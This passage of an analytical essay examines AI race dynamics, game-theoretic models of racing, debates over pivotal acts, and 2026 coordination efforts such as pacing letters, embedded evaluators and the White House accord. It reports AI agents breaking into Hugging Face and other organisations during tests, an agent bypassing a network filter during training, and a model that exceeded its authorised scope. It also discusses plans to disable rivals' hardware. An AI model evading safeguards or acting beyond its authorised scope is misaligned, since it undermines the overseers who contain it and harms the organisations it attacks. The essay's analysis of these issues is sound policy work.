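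None of this settles whether the first release is harmful. If Musk was right that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, a single willing company benefits everyone by releasing its model. Commercial motives can also favour release, since a company that trails the leaders may lose little revenue and gain many users by publishing its model, however dangerous it thinks the model is.

### Holding back alone in 2026

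In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability. It had also paused for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error.

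OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to an agent that got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

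These decisions show that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping. But each came after the company had found problems in its own systems. The pauses are therefore evidence that developers correct some errors about the effects of deploying a system, but little evidence of whether they correct errors about what would happen if they did not deploy it.

Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not stop a race by itself, because expecting a larger shared loss does not reduce the advantage of going first. The August pauses only partly fit this prediction, since OpenAI did stop but restarted its largest run within weeks. A break-in also damages the responsible company's reputation and may expose it to legal claims. In Tan's model, such private losses do discourage deployment.

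A single developer can impose a drastic act on everyone but cannot make everyone refrain, and some people think that refraining alone is dangerous. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Sharpe called for a pause in frontier AGI work, supported by binding global safeguards. Shulman replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that if the United States slowed down without a firm agreement, China would catch up and both countries would have less slack for safety work when it mattered most. He compared this to nuclear weapons, where he supports agreed reductions but would oppose NATO destroying its arsenal alone.

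Another commenter, Larks, described three ways in which a pause by one country might help. The other country might gain a large enough lead to be careful, it might pause too because it had less reason to hurry, or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two less likely. He thought the third was partly right, but expected the gap to close anyway, with most of the slowdown coming early, when it matters less.

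Shulman's argument supports making a pause conditional on a lead, as Anthropic does. The argument's strength depends on how long the pause lasts and whether rivals use the time. A leader that stops for two weeks to repair its security gives up much less than a country that stops indefinitely.

### Racing without disagreement

Economic models can explain much of this conduct without assuming that anyone made a mistake. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of disaster but slows the firm down. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

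In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

A much simpler calculation with made-up figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a disaster costs every firm 100, and each firm in the race adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster. With four firms the chance is 8%, and winning is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2. With five firms the chance is 10%, and winning is worth −1. But losing to another firm is worth −10, so each of the five still wants to win, although all would be better off if nobody built AGI.

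According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at a critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because the firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Restricting access to computing power could therefore increase the danger in a small industry.

The model also partly supports Amodei's argument about leverage. If one company commits to a slower and safer approach, and its competitors believe it will keep that commitment under pressure, they should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. But Anthropic's policy allows it to continue development when its lead disappears, which is when a commitment would be hardest to keep and most useful.

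*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a careful baseline and an accelerated programme. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful one has a lower chance, x. If either or both accelerate, both countries lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

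Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. If c is greater, mutual care is stable, but so is mutual acceleration.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25%, so the gain from accelerating is 2. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

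| Cost of catastrophe | Both careful | Only this country accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. If the loss would be 3, it does better to make the same choice as its rival, whether that is being careful or accelerating. With these figures, it should accelerate if it thinks the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of accelerating. If the loss would be 10, that threshold rises to 80%.

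A mistaken fear of a rival can therefore start a race that neither country wants, but only when the catastrophe is severe enough to make restraint possible. In the first row, even a perfect forecast would not help. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and benefits in the same way, and leave differing perceptions for later work.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with smaller rewards along the way. Restraint can be stable even in the first row if careful development brings larger rewards in the meantime. If it earns 0.2 more per round than accelerating alone, mutual care is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 17%. As AGI gets closer, the interim rewards matter less and restraint becomes harder to sustain. Customers who prefer a careful company could therefore help slow a race in its early years, but would have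 less influence near the end.

Tan's model gives the harshest result. With a deployment cost of 1, an even chance of safety and a loss of 100 from a catastrophe, a developer would rather go first than second for any prize above 2, but expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is above 102. Tan calls the range from 2 to 102 the "suicide region" because developers there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger catastrophe widens the region because it raises only the upper limit.

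These models describe causes other than the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom and colleagues define for actors who care only about the common good. The table separates results that depend on differing judgements from those that depend on a private prize.

| Result | Do the actors have to judge differently? | Do they have to want to win? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateralist's curse | Yes, about the value of the act | No |
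| Teams cut their precautions in *Racing to the Precipice* | No | Yes |
| Firms race at a loss in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma in the model by Abraham and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Tan's suicide region | No | Yes |
| Tan's saviour premium | Yes, about whose system is safer | No |

### Whether the curse applies to the race

In the forum comments on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Matthew Barnett disputed Sharpe's account of which of these causes is at work. Sharpe's post blamed a coordination problem, in which everyone may privately think the race is madness but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead.

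Barnett started from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the people who would benefit from faster AI also bear the risk of extinction. In this model, society should speed up AI until the added economic growth no longer outweighs the added extinction risk. A factory can dump waste on its neighbours, but an AI company's founders and investors would die in an extinction along with everyone else. Barnett also thinks that the main benefits, such as higher incomes and medical advances, would be widely shared. He concluded that companies appear to race because they have different estimates of the benefits and dangers.

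Barnett has his own interests and values in this debate. He mentions in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he cofounded an AI startup. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he justifies faster development largely by its benefits to billions of people alive today.

Shulman replied that a company considers only the risk it adds to what its rivals are already creating, and gains a lot from being slightly ahead. A company whose models are months behind may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn large margins. Company leaders may also fear what a rival would do with its power. Each company therefore accepts a little more risk, which raises the baseline for the others. Shulman added that the least concerned companies raise the baseline without any such pressure.

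When the existing risk of catastrophe is higher, adding to it can look less harmful. Suppose a company is considering a shortcut with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. If the risk from everyone else is 10%, the shortcut lowers the chance of survival by 9 percentage points. If the risk from everyone else is 50%, the shortcut lowers it by only 5 points. A company willing to accept a loss of up to 6 points in return for a lead would refuse the shortcut in the first case and take it in the second. By raising the existing risk, one overconfident developer can lead better-informed ones to take risks they would otherwise reject.

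Barnett answered that Musk is an unusual case. To him, the heads of Google and Microsoft seem like ordinary executives who want profits and market share and would lose everything in a catastrophe. He also noted that some pressures slow AI down, because politicians can win credit for restrictions while the downsides fall on the whole world. He thinks the unilateralist's curse is worrying mainly when a project is harmful, since it helps good projects go ahead. In his view, the remaining disagreement is an ordinary one about facts and values.

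But the curse requires only ordinary disagreement. If the companies differ only in their estimates, as Barnett believes, the most optimistic one still sets the pace for everybody. His argument removes the need for a conflict between private and public interests, but it avoids the curse only if faster development is good on balance. Shulman does not oppose AI development as such or want a permanent ban, but he thinks most company leaders who take AGI seriously would like a year or two for safety work if they had no competitors.

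Barnett proposed a test of whether companies would prefer everyone to slow down but feel forced to race. If so, they should be lobbying for international measures that slow everyone, while moving as fast as they can themselves. He knew of no such lobbying in 2025. The result changed in 2026, when the heads of several leading companies publicly supported a slower pace.

The result favours Shulman but does not rule out error. Leaders may have become more worried after a year of incidents, which would mean their estimates changed rather than their incentives. Self-interest could also be enough to explain the result. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A leading company might also like a slowdown that preserves its lead. Expressing public support is easier than lobbying for a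 binding law, so the strength of the evidence depends on what the companies do when governments draft one.

### Error, incentive and convenient belief

Vanity may explain why founders of AI companies believe that they are safer than their rivals, but selection alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 100 wealthy people would all develop AI exactly as safely as Google, but each estimates how much safer they would be, with normally distributed errors centered on zero. If only those who think they are safer by at least one standard deviation start companies, there will be about 16 founders, all convinced that they are safer. The other 84 start none, and their views go unrecorded.

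A blind comparison could help separate the two explanations. Companies could rate safety evidence from all their systems without knowing which company each system belonged to, then rate it again with the names attached. If a company rated its own system higher only when it saw the name, self-serving belief would be the likely cause. If it still rated its own system highest without the name, it might be right, or it might share the assumptions of the people who designed the tests.

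Under the February 2026 policy, Anthropic would proceed if a competitor caught up. A competitor's progress does not make Anthropic's model any safer, so the condition reflects either concern about falling behind or a judgement that pausing alone would do no good. Both motives would lead to the same decision in a close race, but not if a rival that Anthropic regarded as equally careful took the lead. Anthropic could then stop if it were concerned only with safety, but would have to continue if it were concerned with its own position.

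The pauses of 2026 followed evidence of danger, which suggests that the companies were correcting a judgement, but the break-ins also threatened the companies' own interests. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence of judgement, because OpenAI's reported reason was an internal test result, though releasing a model that exceeded its authorised scope could also have been expensive for OpenAI.

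Outsiders would also need the forecasts that companies make about each other to find out whether the most pessimistic company is the one that goes ahead. The reasons the founders have given do not include an estimate of what would have happened without their company. Companies could record such forecasts when they decide, even if they published them later. If Anthropic recorded its estimated lead each time it applied its policy, others could eventually compare that estimate with what its rivals had built.

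## Attempts at coordination between AI developers and governments

Most remedies for the unilateralist's curse require developers to coordinate, and some people who fear AI doubt that developers and governments can manage this in time. In 2022, AI safety researchers disagreed about how to respond. Some held that a careful developer should prepare a pivotal act to stop reckless developers, because nobody else would. Others thought that even planning one would do harm.

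### The dispute over planning to act alone

Critics of pivotal acts agreed with proponents that AGI could kill everybody, and that a group with a safe system would still face the danger of somebody else building an unsafe one. But they denied that the first group would have to shut down the others itself. They argued that AI companies would probably develop startling capabilities before AGI, and could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. The outsiders could then help to write and enforce rules, so no company would have to make every judgement alone.

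The critics also worried about the years before a company disabled its rivals' hardware. A company planning this has to hire people willing to do it, who will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders. Staff who leave will take word of the plan with them. Rivals will then fear for their property, and perhaps their safety, which gives them a reason to hurry and take more risks. The company will also feel pressure to use its system before anyone can stop it. The critics accepted that humanity might need a way to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI system escaping onto the internet, but they objected to AI developers preparing it.

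Their alternative was a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of a large change. For example, some could make the internet much more secure while others designed devices that shut down equipment running rogue AI and installed them in their own territories. The world would change piece by piece, without any single organisation alarming the rest.

Defenders of pivotal acts replied that governments rarely act on this kind of evidence. By 2022 governments had seen frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and had plenty of draft rules, but they had not banned it. Its dangers are easier to understand than those of AI, and far less money depends on it. One defender thought a lone act was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for the hostility it would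 provoke. Others feared that a shared process would slow the most careful project, which would probably already be behind.

The critics answered that this comparison ignored the harm that planning to act alone does before anyone acts. The defenders granted that it does some harm but asked whether the harm is large enough to matter. That depends heavily on the default risk. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a plan to act alone has a 20% chance of making the world safe and a plan for a shared process has a 2% chance, and that if the chosen plan fails, the world has its default chance of survival. If that default is 50%, the shared plan gives a 51% chance of survival, and planning to act alone is worse only if the fear it provokes lowers the default below about 39%. If the default is 10%, the shared plan gives about 12%, and planning to act alone is better even if it lowers the default to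 zero. A sufficiently pessimistic developer will therefore not be swayed by the critics' argument, even if it describes the harm accurately.

The pessimist may still be wrong about the 20%. Burning all GPUs, Yudkowsky's example, would achieve little if countries rebuilt the factories and treated the developer as an enemy. The developer would also have to prevent the rebuilding, which might take a system able to withstand or persuade every major government. Such a system may be almost as hard to build safely as the one the pivotal act was meant to allow more time for. The shared process has a similar gap, because somebody would have to monitor computers worldwide and deal with the countries that refused. A vague description makes this sound gentler than it would be.

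### Promises to yield and plans to pause

OpenAI addressed the danger of a race in its 2018 charter. OpenAI said there that it would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

A developer that kept such a promise would leave one fewer actor able to take a drastic step. But OpenAI would be the one to judge whether the rival was careful enough, and the charter gave outsiders no way to check that judgement. Founders of AI companies tend to think their own company is safer than the others, so several developers could make this promise and keep competing, each sincerely convinced that no other project qualified.

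*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a more precise trigger. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who decides. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, a group of developers agrees in advance on the conditions for pausing. In the third, a single auditor tests all the members' models, and everyone pauses if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

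The third and fourth versions would take the decision away from the developer with the most favourable view of its own system. They would also create a blocking case, in which one failed test stops everybody. If the auditor tests five models and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Requiring two failures would cut that to about 2%, but the developers would then carry on after a single real failure. Since a pause is much easier to undo than a deployment, false alarms are probably better than missed failures. A shared auditor would also help because a developer far behind the leader might otherwise be glad to report a failure that stopped the leader too.

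### The letter from employees

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

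OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count made soon after publication, which used LinkedIn's staff numbers to calculate that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed. Nobody prominent from xAI had signed.

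The companies kept control of their own decisions when they endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote only that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". But the letter gave each company some evidence about its rivals. That evidence matters if restraint is worthwhile only when rivals are likely enough to be careful too, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. In July, a developer that had assumed its rivals would never accept a slowdown learned that many of their senior staff wanted the option of one.

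The signatories did not have to agree about how dangerous AI is. The letter mentions "emerging risks", and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained that this could mean either the break-ins of that summer or the end of humanity. He thinks the letter plays down the danger. thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. The ambiguity also helps with the unilateralist's curse, since people with very different estimates of the default risk can still agree to prepare the same procedure, though they may well disagree later about when to use it.

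On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called for a firmer arrangement in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026). They asked the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would verify compliance. The legislators said that the framework should not replace government action, but that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

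### Evaluators inside the companies

Verification was also the first step in Amodei's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow how quickly they improve their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He had seen little value in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

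In his plan, every leading company first gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps can overlap, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others.

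Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would help against misuse by customers but would not prevent a pivotal act, which a developer could carry out with an unreleased system.

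According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Their access was apparently narrower than the pledge. In December, thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praised the labs for letting evaluators in but said the evaluators did not have the full access of employees. Full access is expensive and inconvenient even for a company with nothing to hide about safety, because it still has intellectual property to protect.

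Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors can legally compel a bank to change its conduct. The AI evaluators can discover that a company is breaking its own rules and report incidents, but the company still decides whether to continue. Evaluators inside one company also learn little about what its rivals would do if it held back. An organisation with staff at several companies could help more, since it would know whether a feared rival was about to deploy, but it would have to reassure companies without revealing commercial secrets.

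In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Three concern risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit the speed of development, through a cap to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and a broader power to control the pace of frontier development. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would show how much of the disagreement coordination could resolve. If he would still refuse, his objection rests on his estimate of the benefits and dangers rather than on fear of being the only one to stop.

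### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

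Each signatory agreed to four layers of control. Its staff monitor models during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems reported.

These layers could catch a mistake before a company acts on it, particularly if the board hears from an auditor who disagrees with the founder. But all four operate within a single company. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces the accord's text, which begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". No signatory promised to wait for another's agreement or to stop if another's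 model failed a test.

The signatories also did not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. They did agree to meet regularly to set standards. If those meetings produced one test for everybody, the accord could come to resemble the third version of coordinated pausing, though it would still need a rule for what happens when a model fails. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

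According to Crowell & Moring, a "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

### Laws and government holds

Laws can bind developers that would never sign a pledge. California, New York and Illinois have enacted what Bores and colleagues call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. How much such laws achieve depends on who checks developers' paperwork. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, separate from the policy it actually uses. He doubts that a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Independent audits should make gaming harder, and Amodei wants federal law to require them as a minimum that states could exceed.

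Alex Bores, one of the New York sponsors, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, Axios reported. OpenAI later signed an accord that includes outside audits, which it can arrange itself. It may have objected to particular bills and not to audits in general, but its conduct is also consistent with accepting oversight more readily when it can choose the auditor.

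An audit gives regulators and the public better information, but it affects deployment decisions only if someone has the power to act on the result. The US government sometimes used such power in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to postpone the general release and offer limited, tiered access.

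In these cases, a company's own favourable estimate was no longer enough for a full release. The government also had to be satisfied, which came close to the rule that any two actors must agree. But officials applied export controls and a capabilities test, neither of which requires anyone to weigh the default risk. Developers can also still use a model internally while its release is on hold.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving a federal agency permanent power to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk. The Decoder reports that Amodei cited the Federal Aviation Administration as an example, since aircraft have to pass inspection before they fly. The rules would cover only developers of the most capable models, with an initial threshold of 10^25 computing operations for training. This would keep the burden off small companies, but an efficient newcomer might reach dangerous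 capabilities below the threshold. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was not confident that legislators would keep up with AI.

### The United States and China

Even when a national government controls the decision, the most pessimistic forecast of what a rival will do can determine the outcome. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump also rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes his reason in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*: "whoever wins AI wins".

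Later that month, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither government agreed to limit its deployment of AI. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. It could keep one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. It does not show either side how close the other is to a powerful system, so it would not have exposed a mistake like the missile gap.

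An agreement on pace would need much more verification. Inspectors could track the chips that each country makes, imports and installs, and use satellite images and electricity records to look for hidden data centres. Sensors or software could monitor what the large clusters are running. Arms control treaties have allowed surprisingly intrusive inspections, though an AI project is easier to hide inside a data centre used for many other things.

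In principle, two states could go further and lock their largest training runs so that neither could start one without the other's approval, much as some nuclear weapons cannot be armed without a code. In the basic model, an act worth −1 has a 29% chance of going ahead if either state can act alone, and a 2.5% chance if both must approve it. Requiring both approvals also lowers the chance that an act worth +1 goes ahead, from 97% to 71%. This looks like a good trade for something irreversible, but it assumes that both states are judging the common good.

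States that distrust each other also have to agree on what a powerful system should be for. They might easily accept a rule that nobody deploys a system until its makers can show that it is aligned. Agreeing on the system's purposes would be harder, because even physics research can produce weapons. Without any agreement, each state can accept the other's deployment or try to prevent it through sanctions, sabotage or threats of force. Sabotage usually only delays a determined state, as it did with Iran's nuclear programme, and it risks war between countries that might otherwise have reached an agreement.

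### Which arrangements change who decides

The table compares the arrangements by who decides whether a developer takes a dangerous step.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can check compliance | Who remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | OpenAI | Nobody | All other developers |
| Coordinated pausing with one auditor (proposal) | The auditor | The auditor | Developers who do not join |
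| "Pacing the Frontier" | Each company | It contains no duty to check | Not applicable |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Evaluators, with limited access | Companies without evaluators |
| White House accord | Each company | An auditor for each company | Non-signatories, including Chinese developers |
| Outside audits required by law | Each company, unless the law adds a power to stop it | Auditors and regulators | Developers beyond the law's reach |
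| US holds on releases | The company and the government | The government | Foreign developers and unreleased systems |
| US–China incident channel | Each government | Nobody | Other countries |

By December 2026, holds on releases were the only arrangements that had taken a decision away from a single company. Most of the others provide information, which helps when a company honestly misjudges the danger of its own system. It helps less when a company misjudges what would happen if it held back, because few of the arrangements reveal anything about rivals. Information alone will not stop a company that knows the danger and would rather release first than second.

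### Vetoes and outsiders

A pact that takes effect only when everybody signs gives each party a veto. In the basic model, a pause worth +1 fails 29% of the time if two parties both have to recognise its value, and 65% of the time if six do. This favours starting with few parties. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter suggested that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since many other countries would follow them.

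A reluctant party rarely has to use its veto, because the others can weaken the text until it signs. The White House accord may have attracted so many signatories partly for this reason. Six rivals signed a one-page text that left each of them in charge of its own systems, and it is unknown how many would have signed a cap on the speed of development. A pact can avoid this problem by taking effect once enough parties have joined, but this leaves some developers outside it.

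Those outsiders cause the second difficulty. If five developers bind themselves to a majority vote, the chance that they carry out an act worth −1 is 3.1%. If one other developer can also act and follows its own estimate, the chance that somebody carries out the act rises to 18.5%. With three outsiders it is 42%, compared with 75% if all eight developers followed their own estimates. The pact lowers the risk in each case, but the more careful its members are, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from outsiders. A pact that slows its members can also give more outsiders time to catch up.

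Competition law makes even the first group harder to form. Rivals that agree to hold back products may break laws against restricting supply, whatever their motive. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, named antitrust as one of the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown, and *Coordinated Pausing* treats it as a main legal obstacle. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A government could remove the problem by imposing the limits itself or by exempting a safety agreement from competition law. Any exemption should ideally be narrow, because companies could also use it to keep out newcomers or raise prices.

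Amodei would keep foreign outsiders behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one). If these work, the democracies can slow down without losing their lead. But Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to curb China's AI and exclude it from global governance. The United States could offer to relax the restrictions in return for verified limits on China's AI development. Amodei instead wants to cooperate on safety while "holding the line on export controls".
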